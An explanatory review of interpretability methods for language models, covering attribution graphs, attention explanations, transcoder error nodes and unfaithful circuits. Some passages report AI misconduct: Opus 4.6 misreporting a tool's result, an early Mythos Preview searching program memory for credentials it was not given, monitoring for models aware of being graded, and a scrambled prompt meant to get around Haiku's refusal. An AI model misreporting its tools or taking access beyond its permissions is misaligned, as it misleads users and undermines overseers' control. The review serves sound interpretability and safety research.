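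An attribution graph helped to explain why Opus 4.6 misreported a software tool's output. In a test, the tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem, but the model said the tool had returned 491, the correct answer. Researchers initially found some features related to deception, so they investigated whether the model intended to mislead the user.

The graph showed two competing mechanisms. In one, the model attended to the tool's result, where an "ends in 92" feature was active. In the other, it attended to an "ends in 91" feature earlier in the prompt, because it had already worked out the answer while reading the question. The second mechanism determined the model's output. Anthropic concludes that the wrong report came from this earlier calculation rather than an intention to deceive.

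Features for deception became active after the model wrote 491, which suggests that it then represented its statement as false. The graph helped separate what produced the answer from what followed it. However, Anthropic doesn't describe any intervention to test this graph, so the explanation has less support than the main claims about Haiku.

For other problems in the same investigation, the researchers used sparse autoencoders and activation oracles. An activation oracle is a version of the model fine-tuned to describe its own activations in words. For instance, when Opus 4.6 unexpectedly answered English messages in another language, the oracle's descriptions mentioned that language long before the reply began.

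The researchers also applied the oracle to the carrot couplet, at the line break where Haiku had represented "rabbit". The oracle described a children's rhyme that probably led to a rabbit. This fits the earlier finding but doesn't show that the representation influences the next line, so on its own it would meet neither of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model for selected partners, lists the main methods used to analyze the model's internals: sparse autoencoders, vectors for emotions and personality traits, steering, and activation verbalizers (previously called activation oracles). The list does not include attribution graphs. In some cases, the researchers also used gradients to estimate how much each feature affected the output, which can identify important features without tracing the steps between them.

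One experiment shows why those steps can matter. An early version of Mythos Preview lacked the credentials for a programming task, so it searched the memory of a running program for them. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the episode. Suppressing this feature made the model use ordinary methods instead. Amplifying it also made the model search for credentials less often, because it more often recognized the danger and refused. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it. Steering showed both effects but did not identify which later features produced them.

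Later system cards also analyze model internals. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered automated monitoring of activations for signs that the model knew it was misbehaving or being graded, and steering against its awareness of being graded. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 included a section on the model's internals.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored features across large numbers of training transcripts to find episodes worth reading. An attribution graph starts from a particular output, so it is better suited to investigating why a model wrote 491. But Hanna and Ameisen point out that a hidden goal may influence a model's behaviour without producing any single token that reveals it. They suggest tracing back from a direction in the model's activations that represents a broader action, such as refusing a request,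 but few researchers have tried this.

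## Frozen attention patterns and the attempts to explain attention

An attribution graph shows what attention heads carried from one token to another, but not why they attended to that token. Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which this omission mattered little. They report that on many other prompts it makes the graphs "essentially useless".

### What the graphs leave out

A simple example is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". In the attribution graph, strong edges lead directly from "Sally" features at the first mention of the name to the output "Sally". This shows that the model predicted the name because it had occurred earlier, which is already obvious from the prompt. The graph doesn't explain why the attention heads attended to "Sally" rather than "visiting".

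Researchers can answer this question for a two-layer toy model with the 2021 method. An induction head attends to "Sally" because an earlier head has marked it as the token after "Aunt", and researchers can find this match in the QK circuit. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their result on this prompt might seem like "a kind of regression".

Researchers can make a good guess at the missing step in induction, but multiple-choice questions are harder. When asked in which year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to the letter "B" in the question and to a feature that is active on the tokens after it, but doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to be active on correct answers. Interventions showed that these features were crucial, but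 the team could only conjecture how they influenced attention.

An example with invented numbers shows how a graph can miss an important feature. Suppose a head at the second "Aunt" divides its attention between "Sally" and a token at the start of the text, whose score is 0. A "name of an aunt" feature at "Sally" has an activation of 2 and interacts with an "Aunt" feature at the second "Aunt". Each unit of the "name of an aunt" feature's activation adds 1 to the score of "Sally", so that score is 2 and the head gives "Sally" a weight of e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88.

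The head's OV circuit reads a separate "Sally" feature and would add 5 to the logit of "Sally" at full attention. It carries over nothing from the "name of an aunt" feature. The table shows what happens when a researcher changes that feature:

| Activation of "name of an aunt" | Real attention to "Sally" | Real effect on the logit | Effect with frozen attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (original) | 0.88 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
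| 0 (removed) | 0.50 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| −2 (reversed) | 0.12 | 0.6 | 4.4 |

In the attribution graph, the edge from this feature to the output is zero, so we would predict that removing the feature makes no difference. In the real model, removing it lowers the logit by 1.9 and reversing it lowers the logit by 3.8.

The original intervention experiments could not reveal this gap because Ameisen and colleagues also froze the attention patterns at their recorded values. An experiment on the "name of an aunt" feature would have shown no effect, which would have seemed to confirm the graph. Their successful interventions are evidence about what information the heads move, given where they attend, but not about how the model computes where they attend.

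Many researchers still freeze attention. For example, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the *circuit-tracer* library to build its graphs and treats the attention computations as constants.

### Attention scores as sums over pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues published a partial solution. Before the softmax, a head's score for attending from position i to position j is x_iᵀ W_QK x_j. This is linear in each of the two vectors, so one can expand it as soon as one can write the vectors as sums of features. Kamath and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, which split each vector into active features, a fixed bias and a reconstruction error. Multiplying out the score gives

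Σ_m Σ_n a_m a_n (f_mᵀ W_QK f_n) + terms that involve a bias or an error

where a_m and f_m are the activation and direction of feature m. The index m runs over the features at the query position i, and n over those at the key position j. Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions. In the invented example, the pair of "Aunt" and "name of an aunt" would contribute 2 to the score and appear at the top of the list.

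This decomposition is the 2021 QK table with features in place of tokens. If 100 features are active at each of the two positions, one attention score is the sum of 10,000 terms, one for each pair of features, so researchers sort the terms by size and read only the largest.

They also need to know which heads to examine. An edge between two transcoder features can combine many chains of heads. If each layer has 12 heads, information can pass through any one of them or stay where it is, which makes 13 options per layer. Over ten layers, that gives about 138 billion paths, before counting the different tokens a chain can pass through.

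Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer, so that each edge spans a single layer and no chain contains more than one head. The attention part of an edge from feature s to feature t is then a sum with one term per head:

Σ_h a_s a_t (v_t · W^h_OV v_s) A^h_ts

The vectors v_s and v_t are the features' directions, and A^h_ts is head h's attention weight from the target's position to the source's. Each term is a head loading, the share of the edge due to one head. A researcher can pick an edge, find the heads with the largest loadings, and read the QK attributions for those heads.

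The drawback is that the graphs no longer use transcoders. Kamath and colleagues also tried keeping transcoders for the MLP layers and adding features for the attention layers, but the errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs. Autoencoders on the residual stream gave smaller errors overall. But an edge may now pass through a real MLP layer, which makes its attribution nonlinear, a problem that transcoders had solved. Kamath and colleagues warn that these attributions may be hard to interpret or apply only to the prompt in question.

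### What the interventions showed

On the Aunt Sally prompt, a small set of heads carried the information from "Sally" to the second "Aunt". Their QK attributions suggest that they combine two rules, one for attending to any name and one for attending to names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where these heads computed their attention scores, so the information the heads could carry over stayed the same. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

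Kamath and colleagues also traced how "Sally" came to represent the name of an aunt. Another group of heads attended from "Sally" to the word before it. Their attention scores came mostly from "first name" features at "Sally" and features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the earlier token. This is the first step of the toy induction circuit, except that these heads match a name with a title and presumably also use position. Kamath and colleagues left out the effect of position, which would matter in a text with several titles.

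With "Aunt Mary Sue", two kinds of feature pair contributed independently to the attention scores. "Mary" features at the current token interacted with "token after Mary" features at "Sue", and features for names of aunts and uncles interacted with each other. Pairs that mixed the two kinds contributed little. This account is simplified, since several other kinds of pair also affected the scores.

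The second case was the French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit" (small), which Haiku completes with "grand". The earlier graph had edges from features for smallness to features for largeness, and Kamath and colleagues suspected that certain heads turn a meaning into its opposite. They found that a limited set of heads carried these edges. When they inhibited the "opposite" features on the query side, the model shifted from "grand" to "petit" and to synonyms such as "faible". Inhibiting "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

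For the multiple-choice question, the heads generally tended to attend to "correct answer" features, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues suppressed these features on option B and added them to A or C, again on the key side. The model's answer changed, which supports the mechanism that Ameisen's team could only conjecture. This explains how the model finds the option marked as correct, but not how it marks that option. The "correct answer" features seem to combine features for 1945 with features for the end of the war, but error nodes hid the rest.

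The most surprising case was a question about whether a banana is yellow. Haiku answers "Yes", but "No" if the colour in the question is red. The researchers traced both answers back to rather similar features at "banana", many of them generic features for nouns. The answers differed in which of two sets of heads, which they call concordance and discordance heads, carried the information. Concordance heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and discordance heads attend to it when the colour doesn't. The features and summed edges alone would not have shown this difference.

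In the version with yellow, Kamath and colleagues suppressed a "yellow" feature and injected a "red" one in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer became "No". The same heads seem to distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. The team did not find clear evidence in either case that the model first works out the right answer and then compares it with the stated one.

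Elhage and colleagues detected copying by examining eigenvalues, and the same analysis applies to W_QK. Its eigenvalues are mostly positive for concordance heads, which therefore tend to attend where the query and key match. They are mostly negative for discordance heads, which tend to attend where the query and key conflict. These eigenvalues don't depend on the autoencoders' features, so they are independent evidence for the interpretation.

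### Competition between positions

QK attributions explain the attention score at one position, but the attention weight also depends on the scores at all the other positions. For example, the terms that pair a query feature with the fixed bias on the key side may be large, but they are the same for every key position, so the softmax cancels them out. A feature can also increase attention to one token by lowering the scores of other tokens. Kamath and colleagues can compute the attributions at every position, but they have to look for the important competing tokens by hand.

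Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, take this competition into account. Their method, ACC++, starts with one head that attends from one token to another:

1. It splits the residual stream at the two positions into what each earlier head, MLP layer and embedding wrote there.
2. It splits each of these contributions again, along the singular vectors of W_QK. These are the paired directions through which the head compares queries with keys.
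3. It estimates how much each piece affects the attention weight after the softmax, and removes the pieces with the largest effect until the weight falls below a threshold.

A piece therefore counts only if it raises the token's score relative to those of competing tokens. Repeating the procedure for each earlier head produces a circuit, and the trace needs only one run of the model and no trained substitute. On the indirect-object task in Gemma 2 2B, the circuits averaged 87 components and 215 connections. The previous version of the method, which replaced the softmax with a linear approximation and identified the pieces less precisely, needed 688 components and 7,086 connections.

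Franco and colleagues had a language model describe what each connection responds to, and counted a connection as interpretable if its description fit the strongest examples reliably better than random ones. By this lenient criterion, 63 per cent of the connections in GPT-2 small were interpretable, but only 31 per cent in Gemma. The circuits in GPT-2 depended heavily on the order of the two names, which suggests that a single circuit for the whole task, like the one Wang and colleagues described, may blend several mechanisms.

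ACC++ loses detail about the MLP layers. Each layer appears in the circuit as a single component, so a researcher can see that it influenced where a head attended but not which features it used to do so.

### Building a substitute for attention layers

Transcoders made MLP layers easier to trace, so an obvious idea is to train a similar substitute for attention layers. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes several preliminary attempts at Anthropic. The team first trained a layer with a very large number of simple heads to imitate an original attention layer. Some of these heads were interpretable, including a few that seemed to perform induction, but the team couldn't solve some training problems.

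Multitoken transcoders were the next attempt. Each feature reads from one token and writes to another, and its attention pattern is a mix of the original heads' patterns in fixed proportions. Many of the resulting features were easy to interpret. One, for example, attends to surprising items, such as a 2 in a long list of 1s. But because a multitoken transcoder reuses the original patterns, it can show what information a feature moves and where, but not why the model attends there.

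Jermyn and colleagues tried to explain the attention patterns themselves by reconstructing them from matched pairs of query and key features, in which each query feature interacts with only one key feature. This would avoid the long lists of pairs in QK attributions. In the simplest version, they struggled to match the original patterns with a reasonable number of active features. About a thousand features for induction accounted for nearly all of the match they achieved, and adding more features hardly improved it.

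He, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University, made more progress in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. They replaced each attention layer with thousands of simple heads, only a few of which are active at each token. Each head in this design, called Lorsa, writes along a single direction, like a transcoder feature. Groups of heads share a QK circuit as large as an ordinary head's, because smaller circuits worked much less well. For Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced the 32 heads in each layer with about 32,000, of which 128 are active per token, and the number of parameters rose eightfold.

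On the prompt "36+62=", three of these heads carry the first number to the last token. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. Haiku's graph for addition also combined rough size with the last digit, but because attention was frozen, it could not show what each head contributes to moving the numbers.

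The next step, a complete replacement model, came in February 2026, according to the release notes for OpenMOSS's software library, *Llamascopium*. Such a model replaces the MLP layers with transcoders and the attention layers with Lorsa heads. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a public tool that draws graphs from a complete replacement model of Qwen3-1.7B. Attention heads have their own nodes in these graphs, and for each head the tool lists the query features, key features and query-key feature pairs that contributed most to where it attended.

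This restores the missing explanation, but only for the substitute's attention. He et al. trained Lorsa to match the original layer's output, not its attention patterns, and they report that Lorsa's QK circuits do more than copy the original ones. A Lorsa head could therefore move the right information for a different reason than the original heads did. QK attributions avoid this risk because they expand the original heads' attention scores.

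One argument for such substitutes is that ordinary heads may be the wrong units to study. A model may spread one attention behaviour over several heads, much as it spreads features over neurons. If this attention superposition occurs, reading the QK circuit of a single head could mislead. Jermyn and colleagues found that restricting each feature to one head meant two to four times as many features had to be active to reach the same accuracy. Zhengfu He and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of their Lorsa heads correspond to behaviours spread over several original heads.

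Some of the same Anthropic researchers were more cautious a year later. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) suspect that attention superposition exists, but say they have no confirmed example in a real language model. The earlier results show that a substitute describes a layer more compactly when its units can span several heads, but not that the model itself works with such units.

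Luger and colleagues also point out that multitoken transcoders and Lorsa share a weakness. Each of their units writes along one direction, while an ordinary head can copy almost any token, so both methods split a behaviour such as induction into many units. The Lorsa heads for the small model Pythia-160M include separate heads for induction on "ve", on last names and on abbreviations, although a single general rule might describe them better.

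### Studying the original heads

Other researchers study a head's queries and keys without building a substitute. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property they want to find, such as whether a word belongs to the category that a question asks about. They collect a head's query vectors q and key vectors k for cases in which the property matches and cases in which it does not, then compute

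ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | no match]

where E is the average. If everything else is the same in both groups, it cancels out, and ΔC contains only the interaction due to the property. Its singular vectors give the directions that encode the property in the queries and in the keys.

In some attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B that pick items of a given category from a list, each of five categories took up just one direction. Lee and colleagues took two words, such as a fruit and an animal, and swapped their components along these five directions. Much of the attention moved to the other word, whereas swapping components along five random directions had far less effect. Some attention stayed on the original word, so these heads also use something besides the five directions.

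Lee and colleagues also gave the model a list of items and boxes, then asked which box an item was in. Some heads used both the item's place in the list and its identity. Place took up two or three dimensions, and identity took up nine or ten. Changing both moved most of the attention to another box. They can also calculate how much of a score their properties leave unexplained.

The method needs no training or autoencoders, so it has none of the reconstruction errors that autoencoders introduce. But researchers have to know which property to look for, and they need prompts that vary only that property. Someone who had never thought of the concordance heads would not have found them this way. In toy experiments, the method also failed to separate two properties when the head had too few dimensions to keep them apart.

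HeadVis, an interactive tool, is better suited to finding such surprises. It shows what a head attends to across a large collection of text, together with QK attributions for any pair of tokens. Luger and colleagues used it to re-examine a head from the multiple-choice circuit and found that none of the passages on which the head was most active were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to attend more broadly to whatever content the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. It did much the same when the model classified the sentiment of a text or followed a dialogue between two speakers. The 2025 account of the multiple-choice answer still holds, but "answer selection" describes only one use of the head. Luger and colleagues are not sure that all its uses amount to a single behaviour.

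Another head did have several roles. Researchers already knew that it helps measure the width of a line of text, but it also links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and joins the pieces of long words. QK attributions for individual years suggested a simple rule for all years from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried every year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. A list of the features behind one attention score can therefore look complete and still be wrong about other inputs.

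With HeadVis, a person manually examines one head and usually one pair of tokens at a time, so it does not produce a circuit for a whole prompt. It also does not make competition between positions any easier to see. For instance, Luger and colleagues would like to know how often a head follows a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B".

### Training a model to attend to less

QK attributions would be easier to read if each edge involved fewer heads. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) therefore gave every attention weight a gate that either lets it through or sets it to exactly zero. They then trained the model further to open as few gates as possible while keeping its loss close to the original value.

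GPT-2 kept only 0.22 per cent of its attention connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B, a larger open model, kept 0.44 per cent, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. At most positions in the altered GPT-2, a typical head attended to nothing. On a task that requires copying a letter from a repeated sequence, 9 heads accounted for 90 per cent of the altered model's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 heads in the original.

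Draye and colleagues then trained cross-layer transcoders for both versions of GPT-2 and compared ten attribution graphs. The altered model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key positions to account for 90 per cent of an average edge. Computing these contributions took minutes per graph instead of hours.

On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for 80 per cent of the connection from "large" to the answer "small". In the original model, it took more than forty. Features for "opposite" and "large" drove the keys of these five heads, while features for words in quotation marks or brackets drove the queries. Draye and colleagues think this agrees with the results on Haiku, although in Haiku the "opposite" features acted mainly through the queries.

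These clearer graphs describe a model that the researchers have altered. Its loss is almost the same as the original GPT-2's, but it may have learned a simpler way to find the antonym, so we can't tell from the five heads which of the original forty mattered most. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, names the need for further training as the main limitation of this approach. Draye and colleagues also found that training cross-layer transcoders for OLMo-7B would take too much compute, so they could not check whether a larger model's graphs become simpler too.

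## What the graphs miss, and whether they describe the model's own mechanisms

Even if an attribution graph explained attention, it would still be missing some of the MLP layers' computation, because a transcoder reproduces only part of it. The transcoder may also reproduce that part through steps the model doesn't use, in which case the graph is wrong about the model even where nothing seems to be missing.

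### Error nodes and coverage

Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write a macro that searches for passwords, but scrambled the request's spelling and capitalization. Haiku refused. The graph contained features related to refusal at the start of the reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. No edges lead into an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what had set off the refusal.

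The scrambled text was very unlike the transcoder's training data, which probably explains the large errors. People who try to get around a model's safety training often write unusual prompts, so the method may be weakest on some of the prompts that safety researchers most want to explain. It also fails on other prompts, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report in their joint review that error nodes are often so common that they block the important circuits.

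Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on an answer that traces back to the prompt through features alone. The completeness score is the share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over all nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more.

The small Dallas graph worked out earlier had a replacement score of 0.725. In that graph, 0.75 of the input to "Texas" came from sources other than the error node, as did all of the input to "say Houston" and 0.9 of the input to "Austin". Their influences on the output were 0.7 and 0.1, and the output itself counts as 1. The completeness score is therefore

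(0.7 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 1 + 1 × 0.9) / (0.7 + 0.1 + 1) ≈ 0.85

A step with well-explained inputs raises the completeness score even if the trace fails further back, while the replacement score counts only influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues publish both scores for a sentence about how to arrange an interview with a patent examiner, which their 18-layer model completes with "telephone". Both designs had 10 million features:

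| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two designs explain single steps about equally well, but the cross-layer transcoder explains far more of the whole path. Per-layer transcoders produce longer paths, which may explain the gap, because each step loses some influence to error nodes. If every node gets a fifth of its input from error nodes, a path of two steps keeps 0.8² = 0.64 of the influence, while a path of four steps keeps only 0.8⁴ = 0.41. On a larger set of prompts, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other change to the method. Adding features also helped, with diminishing returns.

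Pruning removes more of the explanation. The next table gives the results for a task in which the model has to complete a made-up organization's acronym. The threshold is the share of total influence that the remaining nodes keep.

| Pruning threshold | Completeness | Nodes left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.8 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 27 |

A diagram simple enough to read at a glance is even smaller. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) scored a public diagram for the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B, which had 21 hand-labelled features sorted into five groups. Its completeness score was 0.70, but its replacement score was only 0.30. Their automatic method sorted 458 features into eight groups and raised the scores to 0.83 and 0.53.

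None of these scores measures understanding. A feature counts as explained even if its label is inaccurate, and Ameisen and colleagues say their labels are typically much too coarse to predict exactly when a feature is active.

### Features that stay off

An attribution graph shows only active features, but an answer can also depend on a feature being inactive. When a user asks Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, "known answer" features inhibit the "can't answer" features. If this inhibition switches a "can't answer" feature off completely, the graph for "Basketball" omits both the feature and the inhibition that kept the model from declining.

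A researcher who suspects that an inactive feature matters can add it to the graph and trace what suppressed it. But nearly all of the transcoder's millions of features are inactive at any one token, so the researcher has to know which ones to check. Lindsey and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the unknown Michael Batkin. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more general search for inactive features that would become active if the researcher removed a single active feature.

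The fixed weights between features might seem to offer another way to find inhibition, since they don't depend on any prompt. However, many of the largest weights are the interference described earlier, between features that are never active together. The adjusted weight that Ameisen and colleagues use to filter it out is called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

TWERA_ij = V_ij × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

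Here V_ij is the fixed weight from feature i to feature j, a_i and a_j are their activations, and E is the average over a large sample of text. If two features are never active together, E[a_i a_j] is zero and the connection disappears.

The same calculation removes real inhibition. If feature i always prevents feature j from activating, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is zero however strong the inhibition is. The adjustment also gives high scores to some connections with tiny weights because their features are so often active at the same time. It covers only direct connections at a single token, so it leaves out all the information that attention heads move between tokens.

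Researchers can still learn something about what features do from the adjusted weights. In the earlier test with groups of lookalike features, Anthropic reports that Claude's average rank score improved from 0.457 to 0.381 when it also saw each feature's strongest connections by TWERA. A list of the tokens each feature promotes improved the score only to 0.446.

### Features that are too specific

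As mentioned earlier, Haiku's transcoder has no single "say 'during'" feature. This is an example of feature splitting, in which a transcoder has many narrow features instead of a general one. Larger transcoders seem to split this concept more finely. A smaller transcoder might have more general features, but it would leave more of the computation in error nodes.

A general feature can also fail to activate on cases that narrower features cover. For example, a feature for US cities might not activate on New York or Los Angeles because each has its own feature. This is called feature absorption, and it makes the general feature's absence from a graph weak evidence that the model isn't using the general concept.

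Splitting also makes it hard to tell whether two prompts share a mechanism. A model might choose "during" in the same way in two sentences while the transcoder represents that choice with different features in each, so their graphs would look like two mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the overlap between graphs as a lower bound on how widely a mechanism applies. Grouping features by hand reduces the problem, but it takes time, and different members of a group may be active on different prompts.

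Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is rough because they have no fixed criterion for a satisfying result. Even in the successful cases, they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. They also warn against relying on the method in a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe to use. Finding no dangerous reasoning in the graphs should only slightly lower our estimate of the danger, since the method could easily have missed it.

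### The same output by different steps

The gaps described so far are at least partly visible, since large error nodes show that a graph is incomplete. Mechanistic unfaithfulness is harder to detect, because a transcoder can reproduce the MLP's outputs perfectly while using a different mechanism.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which can sort the same list by different steps. A transcoder has less freedom, because it has to match the model's state after every layer. Two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every operation would probably be the same program.

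Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom than per-layer ones, because a feature can write to a late layer without passing through the steps in between. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other in layer after layer. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful here to the extent that the original model relies on such an exchange. The per-layer graph can't establish whether it does, since that graph also describes a substitute for the model.

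To measure faithfulness more broadly, they took 20 prompts and removed every feature in each graph, one at a time, from the original model. They compared the effect on each later feature with the influence calculated from the graph. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 means that the two measures rank all the pairs of features in the same order and 0 means no relation between the rankings. Few pairs had a large predicted influence and no measured effect, or the reverse.

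This is good evidence that the graphs identify which features affect which others, but the test was fairly lenient. It did not check whether effects were positive or negative, and the researchers used constrained patching over a range of three layers with frozen attention, which guarantees some of the direct effects.

In a stricter test of the local replacement model as a whole, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change to it and to the original model at a single token, then measured how the change spread through later layers. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions) and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. At that similarity, even a change of the best possible size would leave an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the error probably comes from the direction. In more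 detailed results for different layers and kinds of change, the cosine similarity was between about 0.6 and 0.8.

In later layers, the direction of the change became gradually less accurate, and its size could become wildly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalization is the cause. In the original model, a larger change also increases the normalization divisor, which limits how far the change can grow, but the local replacement model keeps the divisor fixed. Both models had frozen attention in this test, so the results don't include errors caused by freezing it.

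Per-layer transcoders did about as well as cross-layer transcoders on direction. Their error was smaller one layer later but grew slightly faster after that. So the shortcuts in a cross-layer transcoder don't seem to make it less accurate overall by this measure, even if they hide particular steps.

These results look worse than the successful experiments on Haiku, partly because the Haiku experiments were a less demanding test. They usually changed a whole group of features and checked only whether later groups and the answer moved in the expected direction. A fully faithful graph would predict how much any feature affects any other.

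### A transcoder that memorizes an example

Olah's toy model shows that even a one-layer transcoder can be unfaithful. The original network computes the absolute value of each of its inputs with two ReLU neurons:

|x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Most inputs are zero, and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data finds essentially the same neurons. Olah then repeated one example, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so often that it made up 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder developed a new feature that adds

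p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output, where λ and b are constants. It recognizes the repeated example and produces the right answer for it in one step. Olah calls it a datapoint feature. The original network treats p like any other input, so the transcoder has memorized something that the original did not.

The sparsity penalty favors the datapoint feature because it handles p with one active feature, while the faithful solution needs three. Olah found that datapoint features became more likely as p was repeated more often and as the penalty increased.

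If, for example, λ = 1 and b = 2, the datapoint feature's activation on p is 3 − 2 = 1, so the output is exactly right. If only the second input rises, from 1 to 1.1, the original network's first three outputs become (1, 1.1, 1). The datapoint feature's activation rises to 1.1, so the transcoder outputs (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) unless another feature corrects it. An attribution graph for p would therefore show the second input contributing to the first output, a connection that doesn't exist in the original network. The graph's error node would still be zero, and its coverage scores would be perfect.

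Language models may well memorize text that recurs in their training data, so a datapoint feature could be faithful. The toy model shows only that finding such a feature in a transcoder isn't enough to conclude that it is. Olah presents the work as very preliminary and asks readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

Olah also tried Jacobian matching, which penalizes differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original's. The Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The penalty removed the datapoint feature, although some other features remained slightly distorted. It is unclear how well this would work on a language model, because a transcoder might match the Jacobian with features that barely contribute to the output. Olah also expects superposition to add small entries to a real model's Jacobian that a good transcoder should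 not copy.

Defenders of attribution graphs can reply that a graph supplies only a hypothesis, which experiments on the original network can test. Changing the second input and letting the original layer respond would expose this hypothesis as false, because the first output wouldn't move. Suppressing the datapoint feature, however, would seem to confirm it. Subtracting what the feature writes lowers all three outputs, as the graph predicts, but only because the researcher has changed them directly.

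### Skipped steps

A cross-layer transcoder can also merge two real steps into one. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, first posted in February 2026, Lange and colleagues built a two-layer network by hand so that they would know its mechanism. It has four inputs, each either 1 or −1, and tests whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

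e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. If the values are the other way round, f is 1, and if they are equal, both neurons are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This gives 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

Lange and colleagues trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the network perfectly. The per-layer transcoder computed the second step from the results of the first, as the network does. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder used no features in the second layer. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output. A graph built from this transcoder would show the answer coming directly from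 the inputs, without e, f, g or h.

The sparsity penalty encourages this because, as shown earlier, it is much smaller for one feature that writes to several layers than for a separate feature in each.

A network with 16 possible inputs is an easy case for a lookup table, as Lange and colleagues acknowledge. In a language model, a table that replaced several steps might need far too many features, so they looked for signs of skipped steps in real models. In GPT-2 small, their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the contribution to the answer in cross-layer graphs came from features in the first two layers, while in per-layer graphs the contribution built up steadily with depth.

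This pattern would also appear if cross-layer transcoders were working as intended and representing a repeated feature once, at the layer where it first occurs. To tell the two explanations apart, Lange and colleagues propose interrupting what one layer of the original model passes to the next. The behaviour should survive if the layers only amplify the same information, but break down if a later layer transforms an earlier layer's result into something new.

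They did not run this test on a language model, but they studied one example closely. Gemma 2 2B has memorized the MIT licence, a common software licence, and correctly continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer graph included features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs and promote another such verb. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 other prompts. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

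The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph, where most connections ran directly from early features for individual tokens. Someone who read only that graph would conclude that the model recites the licence from memory. The per-layer graph suggests that the model relies heavily on general grammar and makes a smaller correction from memory.

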